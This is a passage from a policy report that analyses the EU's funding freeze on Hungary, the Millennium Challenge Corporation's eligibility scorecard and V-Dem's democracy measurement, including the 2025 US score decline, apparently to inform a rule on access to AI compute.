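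Other problems lay outside the list of conditions. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other groups (TASZ 2025) reported that two broad justice laws and a constitutional amendment that Hungary adopted in 2024 neither made case allocation in the lower courts more transparent nor fixed the long-standing problems with judges' pay. A government can therefore satisfy a condition about the supreme court without changing the lower courts, which hear most cases.

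On 2 December 2024, the Orbán government notified the Commission of a new law in another attempt to lift the bar on commitments to public interest trusts, which control many Hungarian universities. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches* reports that two weeks later the Commission found that the law did not remove the risk of conflicts of interest on the trusts' boards, and kept the measures in place. Hungary sought only to lift that bar, not to recover the €6.3 billion, although part of that money was about to be lost permanently.

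The government took yet another approach to the recovery fund. By April 2026 it had carried out some of the reforms on the required 27-point list, mainly in late 2023, but the Commission had never officially assessed them. Agence Europe's *Hungarian post-Covid-19 recovery plan* quotes a Commission spokesman's explanation that Hungary had made no payment request. Perhaps the government expected a refusal.

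The Commission also monitors the rule of law more broadly. Its July 2025 report found that Hungary had made progress on only one of the previous year's key recommendations, according to a resolution of the European Parliament (2025).

### How €6.3 billion became €4.2 billion

The EU assigns cohesion money to particular years, and each year's suspended share lapses after about two years. Later reforms cannot bring it back.

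Hungary lost the first share at the end of 2024. Bankwatch, a network of environmental groups that follows EU spending, put the loss at €1 billion and warned that Hungary would lose another €1 billion at the end of 2025 if nothing changed. Nothing changed, and Hungary lost the second share too. These two losses account for almost all of the difference between the roughly €6.3 billion the Council suspended and the €4.2 billion it restored in October 2026. The remaining €0.1 billion is probably rounding. If the suspension had continued, a third share would presumably have lapsed at the end of 2026.

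A deadline of this kind is meant to make governments act by taking money away if they delay. The Orbán government accepted that loss twice, and the loss fell largely on its successor, which carried out the reforms but still could not recover about €2 billion. A funder that wants to reward a change of government might prefer to keep suspended money available for longer. The argument for letting it lapse is that a government has less reason to act now if it knows it can still get the money later.

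### The 2026 election and the remaining money

Péter Magyar's opposition party won the election of 12 April 2026 overwhelmingly. Eleven days later, with Orbán still in office, Hungary dropped its veto on a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine, ending what Liboreiro (2026) describes as a two-month impasse. If the Commission hoped in December 2023 that releasing money would secure Hungary's cooperation, it got little in return.

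Magyar's government dealt with the recovery fund first because, as ARY News' *Hungary's race to access EU's 10.4 billion euros is ambitious but possible* explains, the fund would stop accepting new milestones at the end of August, whereas Hungary had several years to obtain the frozen cohesion money. An EU official called the August deadline "ambitious, but not impossible". In late May, Magyar and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced an agreement in Brussels. The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026) reports that it covered the recovery money and the €4.2 billion still suspended under the conditionality regulation. Another €2.2 billion of cohesion money would be released after further steps on academic freedom, including a gradual end to the public interest trusts. Von der Leyen said that Hungary had more to do on the child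 protection law.

She spoke in May of the €4.2 billion as already unlocked, although its legal status had not yet changed. Hungary sent its formal notification on 9 September, the Commission proposed lifting the measures on 23 September, and the Council approved this on 13 October. The release took 34 days from notification to decision, compared with 232 days to impose the suspension. Much of the work had taken place beforehand, and no dispute between the two sides slowed it down. But the sequence also suggests that the main political decision came before the formal assessment.

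The reforms address several of the defects that the Council identified in 2022. The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026) reports that the Commission credited Hungary with giving the Integrity Authority stronger powers and better access to data, and with making asset declarations more comprehensive. The Commission also credited Hungary with letting courts review more decisions by investigators and prosecutors, and with tightening its rules on procurement and on disclosing who really owns companies. According to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), the Hungarian government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation.

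Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, an EU body that investigates and prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. It applied in May and became the twenty-fifth member, according to CDE Almería's *Hungría se une a la Fiscalía Europea* (2026). Hungarian prosecutors used to make the final decision on whether to prosecute corruption involving EU money, but the European office can now bring such cases itself. Membership may prove the most durable of the changes, because a future government would find it harder to capture an office outside the national hierarchy than a domestic agency.

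The Council's decision also made it possible again for students and researchers at the affected universities to take part in Erasmus+, the EU's exchange programme, and Horizon Europe, its research programme. The Hungarian government expected participation to resume in spring 2027.

The recovery money came with more compromises. The Council amended Hungary's plan on 10 July, and on 25 July Hungary asked to change 36 more measures because parts of the plan were no longer achievable (Council of the EU, 2026). On the day of the August deadline, Hungary declared every milestone complete (Zsiros, *Hungary says it has met all conditions*, 2026). But the Commission announced on 20 November that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the €10 billion, and officials told Euronews that the penalty would be "minimal" (*EU Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn recovery fund payment*, 2026).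 Completing an amended plan is easier than completing the original, so the near-perfect result overstates how much of the original plan Hungary carried out.

There are reasons to be cautious about the speed of the release. In July the Commission's annual report still found significant gaps in the justice system and in the fight against corruption, according to HVG's *Politico* (2026). The conditionality regulation requires a country to close only the gaps that endanger the budget, and Hungary kept legislating over the summer, but it had very little time to apply the newest laws. Ćapeta's main criticism of the 2023 release was that the Commission had not waited for reforms to work in practice. Her Opinion concerned a different regulation, and the 2026 reforms look much more substantial, but it will take some years to see whether they work in practice in the courts, prosecutors' offices and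 tender offices.

The new government also planned to rewrite the constitution to remove the country's president, Tamás Sulyok. Papp (2026), in *Európai Bizottság*, asked Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for the rule of law, whether this would improve checks and balances. McGrath, who had just called the restoration of the rule of law in Hungary a cause for celebration, did not answer and said only that the Commission would follow the Venice Commission's opinion. Sulyok's supporters could fairly ask how the Commission would have reacted if Orbán had removed a president that way. The government's defenders would say that repairing a captured system sometimes requires removing its office-holders. The constitutional tools that damaged a democracy can also be used to restore it, so an outside assessor needs some answer to this problem.

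### Did the freeze work?

The suspension under the conditionality regulation probably achieved its legal purpose, which was to protect the EU budget. For almost four years, the suspended share of three programmes did not pass through a procurement system that the Council distrusted, and this protection did not depend on Hungary reforming. The other 45 percent of the programmes' funds remained exposed, as did much of the money released in December 2023.

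Most people who argue about the freeze ultimately want to know whether it made Hungary more democratic. One reading is that it changed the incentives of both politicians and voters. Orbán's government had little wish to strengthen a judges' council or create an anti-corruption authority, but it did both when billions of euros depended on them. Losing the money also hurt the country. ARY News describes a weak economy and a currency that the recovery money would help support. Any challenger could tell voters that a new government would recover the funds, and the EU's quick agreement with Magyar confirmed this.

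The opposing reading is that nothing important changed until voters replaced the government. Between December 2022 and the election, Hungary recovered none of the €6.3 billion and let about €2 billion lapse. It did not meet even the simple demand to keep top officials off the boards of trusts. The Council lifted the measures six months after the election. On this view, the freeze produced laws with loopholes and gave Orbán a reason to use his vetoes as bargaining chips.

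The record of reforms fits the second reading better. The same government was in office throughout, yet it almost stopped making concessions under the conditionality regulation as money lapsed and the pressure increased. The judicial package is the main exception. It had a short and specific list of demands, and about €10.2 billion became available once the Commission accepted it, so perhaps offering a fixed sum for specific reforms works better than a general demand to make the budget safe. But Orbán could also offer not to use his veto at a summit that week, which may have mattered more than the reforms. The Parliament could not obtain enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

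The freeze's effect on votes is much less certain. Some Hungarians may have blamed Orbán for losing the money, while others may have believed his claim that Brussels was punishing Hungary for disobedience and rallied to him. The election result shows only that any such rally was too small to save him. Hungary held just one parliamentary election during the freeze, and the result also reflected the economy, Orbán's long time in power and the appeal of his opponent.

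Better evidence would have to come from comparisons within Hungary. One of the suspended programmes paid for town and local development, and some places depended on it much more than others. If those places turned against Orbán more sharply than similar places that depended on it less, the freeze probably lost him votes. Surveys that asked the same people before and after the lapses whom they blamed for the lost money would also help. The overall result in April 2026 cannot show whether the freeze changed the vote, because nobody can observe how Hungary would have voted if all its money had been paid.

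Although Hungary is only one case, it shows that even a large sum does not reliably make a government give up control, since Orbán's government forfeited about €2 billion instead. It also shows that a freeze need not be permanent, because the EU released frozen funds soon after Hungary had a government willing to meet its terms.

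## How the Millennium Challenge Corporation turns governance scores into eligibility

MCC, the US grant agency, starts with a numerical test that it applies every year to each country within its income limit. The European Commission, by contrast, built its case against Hungary from audits, investigations and a study of Hungarian contracts. President George W. Bush proposed MCC in 2002. He wanted objective criteria to identify well-governed, reform-minded countries as partners, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards*.

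MCC grants are large for a poor country. MCC's compact with Senegal, which pays for electricity works, is worth $550 million, according to PolicyRisk's *MCC Council Chats Partnerships* (2026).

MCC recently changed how it describes its purpose. Its *Guide to the MCC Scorecard Indicators for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) gave the mission as reducing poverty in developing countries through lasting economic growth. Its *Guide to the MCC Scorecard Indicators for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) described an agency "focused on advancing America's economic and strategic interests", and the scorecard changed in the same year.

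### What a country must pass

For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, MCC scored 105 countries. Of these, 88 were candidates for a grant, and US law barred the other 17 from receiving aid. MCC sorts the countries into three groups by national income per person, because richer countries tend to score better whatever their governments do:

- up to $2,155 (46 countries)
- $2,156 to $4,495 (30 countries)
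- $4,496 to $7,855 (29 countries)

The scorecard has 22 indicators in three categories. Six belong to "ruling justly", which covers corruption, political accountability, freedom and the courts. Ten measure economic freedom, including trade policy and access to credit, and six measure investment in people, including child health. MCC takes the data from outside bodies and often combines or rescales them.

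On 19 of the 22 indicators, a country passes by doing better than the median of its income group. The other three have fixed pass marks. Inflation must not exceed 15 percent, the Government Accountability score must be above 17, and the Personal Freedom score must be above 25. To pass the scorecard as a whole, a country must:

- pass at least 11 of the 22 indicators
- pass Personal Freedom
- pass either Control of Corruption or Government Accountability

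The second and third requirements are the scorecard's hard hurdles.

A country that passes all three fixed tests needs only 8 of the 19 median tests. It could fail four of the six governance indicators (corruption, the rule of law, government effectiveness and freedom of information) and still reach 8 through tests on health and trade. As a partial safeguard, MCC's Board also considers whether a country does "substantially worse" in one category than on the scorecard overall, but MCC sets no figure for this and leaves it to the Board's judgment.

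The results of the median tests also depend on which other countries are in the group, and the groups include the countries that US law bars from aid. Eleven of the 17 barred countries were in the poorest group in fiscal 2026, including North Korea, Syria and South Sudan. To pass the corruption test, a country in that group has to score above the median of a group that includes some of the world's worst-governed states.

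### Where the three deciding scores come from

Control of Corruption comes from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a World Bank dataset that combines many existing surveys and expert ratings. The corruption measure draws on up to 24 of these sources, depending on what is available for a country, and gives more weight to those estimated to be more precise. V-Dem's corruption index is one of the sources, so MCC already uses V-Dem's work indirectly. MCC then subtracts the group median from each country's score, and a country passes if the result is above zero. In fiscal 2025, for example, Bhutan scored 1.53 in a group whose median was −0.40, so it passed with an adjusted score of 1.93.

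Personal Freedom comes from the same dataset's measure of Voice and Accountability, which combines up to 22 sources on free expression, free association, the media and citizens' ability to choose their government. The original scale runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. MCC converts it with this formula:

Personal Freedom = 16.16412 × Voice and Accountability + 37.23711

A pass mark of 25 therefore corresponds to about −0.76 on the original scale. MCC chose the formula so it could keep the pass mark of 25 from an earlier indicator, civil liberties, which came from the US organisation Freedom House.

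The hurdle of 25 excludes governments that are well below the world average in a given year, rather than those that fall below a constant standard of freedom. In the data MCC used, the World Bank scales Voice and Accountability so that the world average is about zero every year. If freedom declined by the same amount everywhere, no country's score would change, and every country that had passed would pass again.

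Government Accountability averages two sources. The TRACE Bribery Risk Matrix estimates how likely a business is to meet demands for bribes, from 0 (least risk) to 100. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI) asks experts to rate political participation, the rule of law and the stability of institutions, from 0 to 10 (best). MCC converts each to a common scale before averaging them:

- converted TRACE = 49.78367 − 0.5251819 × TRACE
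- converted BTI = 5.483139 × BTI − 11.50298

Because the result is an average, a good score on bribery can make up for a poor one on democracy. A country that scored 4 on the BTI would get 10.4 points from it, well short of 17, but would still pass if its TRACE score were below about 49.9. If either source has no data for a country, MCC uses the other alone.

All the figures lag behind current conditions. When the Board used the fiscal 2026 scorecards in December 2025, the corruption and freedom scores on them largely described 2023.

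### How a country can fail because others improved

Consider an invented country, Sarenia, with an income of $3,000 per person. The table follows its hurdle scores over two years.

| Test | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Freedom (above 25) | Voice and Accountability of −0.50 becomes 29.2: pass | Unchanged: pass |
| Control of Corruption (above the group median) | −0.35 against a median of −0.40: pass by 0.05 | −0.33 against a median of −0.30: fail by 0.03 |
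| Government Accountability (above 17) | TRACE 60 and BTI 4.5 average to 15.7: fail | Unchanged: fail |
| Indicators passed | 12 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Scorecard | Pass | Fail |

Sarenia's corruption score improved slightly in the second year, from −0.35 to −0.33. But several countries that had scored just below it improved more, which raised the group's median above Sarenia's score. Sarenia still passed enough indicators overall, but it failed the scorecard because it no longer passed either of the two measures in the corruption hurdle.

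If Sarenia's TRACE score had fallen from 60 to 55 in that second year, its Government Accountability score would have been 17.03, and it would have passed the scorecard. It could have done this by reducing the bribery risk to businesses, without holding a fairer election or making its courts more independent.

If Sarenia's income rose above $4,495, it would move to a richer comparison group and face a different education test. MCC judges the poorest group on how many girls finish primary school, the middle group on how many finish lower secondary and the richest on how many finish upper secondary.

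A median test makes sense for sharing out a limited number of grants, because it ranks comparable countries against each other. It works less well as a warning about a particular government. A leader can weaken the courts and still pass if other leaders in the group do the same, and a reformer can lose eligibility despite governing better than before.

### The corruption rule before and after October 2025

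Until fiscal 2025, a country that failed the Control of Corruption indicator failed the scorecard. MCC's October 2025 criteria ended that rule by giving countries an alternative to passing that indicator.

| Requirement | Through fiscal 2025 | From fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result | Pass at least half the indicators | Pass at least 11 of 22 |
| Corruption | Pass Control of Corruption | Pass Control of Corruption or Government Accountability |
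| Democracy and freedom | Pass Political Rights or Civil Liberties | Pass Personal Freedom |

*Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* (Saldinger, 2025) describes the changes as a loosening of key criteria, notably on corruption. That is fair for the corruption hurdle, but the change to the freedom hurdle is harder to classify. A country could previously pass either of two democracy measures, and now has to pass one particular measure that combines political rights and civil liberties.

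The change helps Honduras, which the old rule would have excluded for its corruption score. *Honduras aprueba 14 de 22 indicadores de la MCC* (Quintero, 2026) reports that the country passed 14 indicators, including Personal Freedom and Government Accountability, but failed Control of Corruption, the rule of law and government effectiveness. Liberia did not need the alternative because it passed 12 indicators, including Control of Corruption, according to *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (allAfrica, 2026). Both reports date from November 2026 but call the results fiscal 2026. MCC published the fiscal 2026 scorecards in November 2025, so these may well be the fiscal 2027 results, mislabelled.

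The best argument for the change is that the old hurdle used scores so imprecise that they could put a country on the wrong side of the pass mark by mistake. The Center for Global Development notes that development experts, including some of its own, had long objected to letting so much depend on fuzzy data from perception surveys. The old hurdle was also a median test, so a country could lose its eligibility as Sarenia did. Government Accountability has a pass mark that a government can know in advance and work towards, whatever its neighbours do.

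However, MCC itself calls corruption "an unacceptable tax on economic growth", and the alternative measure covers more than corruption. Half of it is a rating of political institutions, so a country with competitive elections can pass while its officials steal. The new rule also corrects poorly for measurement error, because it helps a country whose corruption score is far below the median as much as one whose score is slightly below. MCC says that when a country passes only one of the two measures, the Board examines why, with advice from the US embassy and other experts. This returns the decision to officials, which the old hurdle had prevented.

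Another objection is that a fixed mark may favor richer candidates. MCC compares countries within income groups because wealth raises scores, but a fixed mark is the same for rich and poor countries. The Center for Global Development found that noticeably more countries in the richest group were passing the new scorecards, and Charles Kenny, also at the center, raised concerns about where that might lead. If richer candidates find it easier to pass, the poorest countries face more competition for the same grants.

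Other changes affect how much a government can influence its score. MCC dropped its indicator for education spending and replaced vaccination rates with deaths from chronic disease among people aged 30 to 70. The Center for Global Development points out that a committed government can improve vaccination rates more readily than it can address the many causes of heart disease or cancer. MCC also brought back an indicator on starting a business, which now relies partly on the successor to the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. The earlier version was based on *Doing Business*, which the bank discontinued after a scandal over altered data.

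On balance, the case for ending the old veto was reasonable, but the replacement is too generous. It lets countries make up for a failing corruption score with strength in a different area. MCC could have kept corruption as a requirement and excused only countries whose scores were too close to the median to tell which side they were on.

### Why the Board chose Ecuador

The US Secretary of State chairs MCC's Board, so foreign policy can influence its choices. Even so, the Center for Global Development found that the vast majority of countries the Board had chosen for compacts over two decades had passed the scorecard in the year they were chosen.

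In December 2025 the Board chose Ecuador for a compact. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites Ecuador's "strong performance on the MCC scorecard" but mostly gives other reasons. Ecuador was willing to make reforms that would stabilise public finances. It had weak growth and little foreign investment, which MCC thought it could help to change. A programme there could also show US commitment to partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. The explanation does not discuss Ecuador's courts, elections or press.

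Ecuador belongs to the richest of the three income groups. Congress added that group to MCC's pool only in December 2024. The Board also picked Bolivia and Guatemala for threshold programmes, which are for countries that do not yet meet the requirements for a compact but show commitment to meeting them. All three countries are in Latin America. Just before the Board met, the Center for Global Development noted that the administration's new National Security Strategy mentioned MCC only once, in a passage on closer engagement with the Western Hemisphere.

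None of this proves that Ecuador was a poor choice, or that a Board concerned only with governance would have rejected it. But a neighbouring government seeking a compact would learn more about how to win one from the administration's regional strategy than from the indicators.

The Board's judgment mattered more because the data were old. Ecuador's freedom and corruption scores mostly described 2023, and President Daniel Noboa took office only in late November of that year. In January 2024 he declared an internal armed conflict with criminal gangs, and he has used emergency powers repeatedly since. The scores that helped Ecuador qualify could not reflect those measures, whether they were justified or excessive. Bolivia shows the benefit of discretion when data are old. The Board could support its newly elected government during an economic crisis instead of waiting two years for that government's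 record to appear in an index.

For the next round, covering fiscal 2027, the Millennium Challenge Corporation (2026) named 91 candidates and 13 countries that US law barred in its candidate list of August 31, 2026. It also raised the income limit to $8,105. Ghana, Guinea, Haiti, Sri Lanka, Syria and Venezuela had come off the barred list, while Afghanistan and Chad had joined it. Targeted News Service carried the notice of the selection criteria on October 9, and the public could comment until November 9. As allAfrica described them the next day, the rules were still the 11-indicator minimum and the either-or test on corruption. The Board usually selects countries in December, according to the Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Process*.

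### Stopping aid after a coup or a flawed election

MCC's suspension and termination policy, not the yearly scorecard, applies to a country that already has a compact. When the Board announced its December 2025 selections, it reminded partner countries that MCC could use the policy in response to a "significant policy reversal".

Coups are the simplest cases. In March 2012 soldiers overthrew Mali's elected president, and MCC ended its $461 million compact that August, about a month before it was due to finish. Most of the money had already gone to an airport and an irrigation scheme, so Mali lost much less than the full $461 million.

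MCC has also acted over elections. After observers and the opposition alleged fraud in Nicaragua's municipal elections of November 2008, the Board froze new spending under a $175 million compact. In June 2009 it cancelled about $62 million that MCC had not yet committed, and Nicaragua kept the rest. A partial cut limits the harm to people who depend on unfinished projects, but it also shows a government that most of its grant is safe once the money is under contract.

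MCC put Malawi's $350 million compact on hold after police killed protesters in July 2011, and suspended it in March 2012. President Bingu wa Mutharika died the next month. His successor, Joyce Banda, reversed several of his policies, and the Board reinstated the compact in June. As in Hungary, funding resumed soon after the leader changed, so it is difficult to say whether the suspension persuaded anyone to change policy.

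A more automatic rule in an annual US spending act bars aid to a country's government after a military coup removes an elected leader, and MCC must leave that country off its candidate list. In August 2026 the rule applied to Burkina Faso, Burma, Mali, Niger and Sudan.

Officials still have to decide that a coup has taken place, and they can delay or avoid doing so. After the army removed Egypt's president in 2013, the Obama administration declined to decide whether it had been a coup, and aid remained legal. In Niger, soldiers seized power on July 26, 2023, but the United States did not formally call it a coup until October 10. MCC paused new work there in August because its own policy let it act without that finding. Soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025. Both countries are on the fiscal 2027 candidate list, with a note that they are candidates only as far as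 the law permits.

Zimbabwe faces a condition closer to an assessment of democracy. According to the Millennium Challenge Corporation, US law bars most aid to Zimbabwe's central government unless the Secretary of State certifies that the rule of law has been restored, including property rights and the freedoms of expression and assembly. The finding that would release the money is therefore made by a single American official, who has many other interests in the relationship between the two countries.

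### Whether countries reform in order to qualify

MCC's supporters claim that the scorecard improves governance before MCC pays out any money, because governments that hope for a compact carry out reforms to pass. They call this the "MCC effect". Three studies tested the claim in different ways.

Johnson and Zajonc (2006), in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, compared potential recipients with other countries before and after MCC's creation, to separate any effect of the programme from general trends in governance. Allowing for those trends, they found that potential recipients improved on 25 percent more indicators once MCC existed. For example, if a comparable country outside the programme had improved on eight indicators, a candidate would have improved on ten.

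The result is encouraging, but it counts how many indicators rose and doesn't measure the size of the improvements. The study also covers only MCC's first few years. Candidates were poorer than the countries outside the pool, and many had other lenders and donors who wanted similar reforms, so MCC may not have caused all of the improvement.

Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, studied only corruption, which was then the indicator a country had to pass. They compared changes in corruption scores between countries that had a reason to seek MCC money and countries that did not, and used a further comparison to remove other differences between the groups. They also varied the time period and the definition of which countries had that reason. Scores improved strongly soon after Bush announced the agency, before it had paid anyone. The effect then weakened as governments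 became less certain about when they would receive aid and how much.

A quick improvement deserves some suspicion because the corruption measure relies heavily on perceptions. A government that announces an anti-corruption drive may impress the experts who rate it long before officials take fewer bribes. The later weakening is more informative, because if ratings had simply been drifting upward in poor countries, there would be no obvious reason for the improvement to fade as the reward became less certain.

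*Measuring the Policy Influence of the Millennium Challenge Corporation* (Parks and Rice, 2013) reports a survey that drew 640 responses from policymakers and development practitioners with experience of 100 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Respondents rated MCC's eligibility standards among the more influential outside assessments of government performance. Such a survey can uncover pressure that no index would record, such as a minister using the scorecard to win an argument in cabinet. But officials have reasons to describe their reforms as responses to a respected standard, and people who worked with MCC may overrate its importance.

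Together, the studies make a modest incentive effect likely, at least in the early years. They concern governments that wanted a grant and could get one through fairly ordinary reforms, such as cutting the cost of registering a business. They do not show that a leader trying to stay in power indefinitely would give up control of the courts for a compact, and Hungary's experience with much larger sums suggests that many would not.

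The effect may also be weaker now. In 2025 MCC ended some programmes during the Trump administration's review of foreign aid, and in fiscal 2026 the Board chose one of 88 candidate countries for a compact. If uncertainty about the reward already weakened the incentive in MCC's first decade, a finance minister today has less reason to take political risks to improve the country's scores.

The December 2024 law offers a way to test whether the incentive still works. It brought a group of richer countries into MCC's pool at once and left out others with incomes just above the new limit. If the incentive works, the newcomers' scores should improve faster than those of the countries that narrowly missed inclusion. Researchers will have to allow for the change in the scorecard less than a year later. Because the main governance data run about two years behind, they cannot expect a clear answer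 before the late 2020s.

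## How V-Dem scores a country and how certain the scores are

MCC's scorecard draws on many assessors, but a rule on AI compute that used V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index would depend on a single number. V-Dem calculates that number from the answers of scholars and other specialists. Its scores for 2025, released in March 2026, include the largest one-year fall in its US series, which begins in 1789.

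### From an expert's answer to an indicator

V-Dem asks experts about specific features of a country's politics, such as media censorship or the independence of the courts. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about political killings. Experts choose one of five answers, numbered 0 to 4. A 0 means killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve them, a 2 means they happen occasionally, and a 4 means there are none.

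V-Dem aims to have at least five experts independently answer each question for each country. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), about 85 percent of the experts are academics, and about two-thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. V-Dem excludes anyone with close ties to a political party or senior officials. Experts state how confident they are in each answer, and V-Dem's statistical model takes this into account.

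Two experts who agree about the facts may give different answers because one is stricter. A simple average would confuse strictness with real differences between countries. V-Dem therefore uses an item response model, a method also used in school testing to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In this model, freedom from political killings has a true value on a continuous scale, which nobody can observe directly. Each expert perceives that value with some error and chooses an answer by comparing the perceived value with personal cut-offs.

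Suppose the true value is 0.5 and two experts both perceive it correctly. The strict one gives a 3 only above 0.8, and so answers 2. The lenient one gives a 3 for anything between 0.2 and 1.1, and so answers 3. The model can attribute the gap to their cut-offs and need not treat it as a disagreement about the country. In general, the probability that an expert gives answer k is:

P(answer = k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

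Here z is the true value, τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the expert's cut-offs on either side of answer k, σ is the typical size of that expert's errors, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. Answers from an expert with a large σ are mostly noise, so they have little influence on the estimate.

To estimate the cut-offs, V-Dem needs experts who have rated the same cases. About 600 experts, or 12 percent, have rated more than one country. Experts have also rated anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same facts, so if their ratings differ, they are applying different standards.

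Errors that persist over time are harder to handle. Pemstein and colleagues point out that experts tend to judge whole periods at once, and that the online survey lets them drag one answer across many years. An expert who misjudges a period therefore repeats the mistake for every year in it. According to *Download the data* (2026), V-Dem gives the model only the changes in each expert's ratings, to avoid counting a repeated answer as many separate pieces of evidence.

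### From indicators to the Liberal Democracy Index

V-Dem combines related indicators into intermediate indices using factor analysis, which estimates the quality the indicators share. It then builds the two parts of the Liberal Democracy Index from these indices.

One part is the Electoral Democracy Index, which covers clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, elected officials and the right to vote. Half of it is a weighted average of these five elements, with the last two counting half as much as the others, so a strong element can make up for a weak one. The other half is the five multiplied together, which penalises a country for its weakest element.

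The other part, the liberal component, is the plain average of three indices:

- equality before the law and individual liberty
- judicial constraints on the executive
- legislative constraints on the executive

With E for the Electoral Democracy Index and L for the liberal component, the formula is:

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an E of 0.5 and a perfect L would score exactly 0.5. A country with perfect checks on its rulers but an E of 0 could score no more than 0.25, because V-Dem does not regard a state without elections as democratic in any sense.

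Coppedge and colleagues say they arrived at this formula "tentatively". They tried several alternatives for the Electoral Democracy Index, and the results correlated with the official version at 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations are reassuring for researchers who compare countries, but less so for anyone who attaches a consequence to a fixed score, because formulas that rely more on multiplication produce lower average scores.

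To carry uncertainty through every stage, V-Dem draws 900 sets of plausible values for the parts, applies the formula to each set, and publishes the median with a 68 percent credibility interval. Even if the model is right, the true score lies outside this interval about one time in three. The interval reflects disagreement and random error among experts, but not mistakes they all share or doubts about the formula.

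### The United States in 2025

The US score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 (interval 0.51 to 0.62) in 2025. V-Dem reports in its release statement that the fall was about three times as large as any other country's that year. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores in the dataset involved a larger one-year drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. The United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”*.

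Scores fell most for freedom of expression and checks on the president. Experts gave much lower ratings to the legislature's investigations of the executive, oversight by other bodies, and academic and cultural freedom, and they reported more government effort to censor the media. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the index of legislative constraints lost a third of its value.

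The ratings of elections hardly changed, because V-Dem asks most of its election questions only in years with a national election and repeats the answers until the next one. The 2025 US score therefore includes the experts' view of fraud and intimidation in the 2024 elections. Ratings of the November 2026 midterms should enter the index when V-Dem publishes its 2026 scores, probably in spring 2027.

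Even so, the Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, because it also covers freedom of expression, which experts rate every year. If elected officials and suffrage both scored 1, and clean elections and freedom of association both scored 0.9, a fall in freedom of expression from about 0.92 to 0.74 would produce the whole decline.

The formula also shows roughly how much each part contributed to the decline. A Liberal Democracy Index of 0.75 with an Electoral Democracy Index of 0.84 implies a liberal component of about 0.89, and the 2025 figures imply about 0.74. If only the liberal component had fallen, the Liberal Democracy Index would have dropped to about 0.66, and if only the Electoral Democracy Index had fallen, to about 0.65. So roughly half of the decline came through the Electoral Democracy Index, even though there were no new ratings of a national election in 2025.

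V-Dem treats a fall like this as more than measurement error when the intervals for the two years do not overlap. This test is fairly lenient. If the errors in the two years were independent and the intervals equally wide, it would find a difference about one time in six in a country where nothing had changed. Many of the same people rate both years, so the errors are probably not independent, which should make false alarms rarer.

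The US result does not depend on such details, because the 2024 estimate was 0.13 above the top of the 2025 interval, a gap that random error is unlikely to explain. The size of the fall is less certain. If we treat the 2024 score as exact, the 2025 interval is consistent with a drop of between 0.13 and 0.24.

### Why a category is not a band of the index

Nord and colleagues also moved the United States down from "liberal democracy", its category for more than fifty years, to "electoral democracy". These labels come from a separate measure, Regimes of the World, which classifies each country using a series of tests.

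| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | The country has no multiparty elections for its chief executive |
| Electoral autocracy | It has such elections, but they are not free and fair, or other freedoms such as expression and association fall short |
| Electoral democracy | It has free and fair multiparty elections and a minimum score on the Electoral Democracy Index |
| Liberal democracy | It also has adequate access to justice, transparent law enforcement and a sufficient score on the liberal component |

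These tests don't use the Liberal Democracy Index. A country that passes the electoral tests but fails any one of the three in the last row is an electoral democracy, however well it does on the other two. A country can therefore score higher on the index than another but fall in a lower category. In 2025, Canada scored 0.74 and the United Kingdom 0.69, and both were electoral democracies, while Italy scored 0.64 and was a liberal democracy.

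Nord and colleagues mark countries whose uncertainty intervals cross the boundary between two categories. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have a plus sign, meaning that they could still belong to the higher category, and Italy has a minus sign because it could belong to the lower one. The US downgrade is therefore considerably less certain than the fall in the US score. V-Dem's Steering Committee, which oversees the project, endorses the main democracy indices but not the categories. A rule that cut off a resource when a country stopped being a "liberal democracy" would depend on the category, which is less certain than the score.

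### Three assessments of the same year

Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research and analysis business, also rate democracy every year. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares their US scores with V-Dem's.

| Assessor | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
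| V-Dem | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18 percent | Electoral democracy |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 3 percent | Free |
| EIU | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2 percent | Flawed democracy |

The United States' scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU all fell, and the EIU's was the country's lowest since that index began in 2006. But relative to each index's scale, V-Dem's score fell six times as much as Freedom House's and nine times as much as the EIU's.

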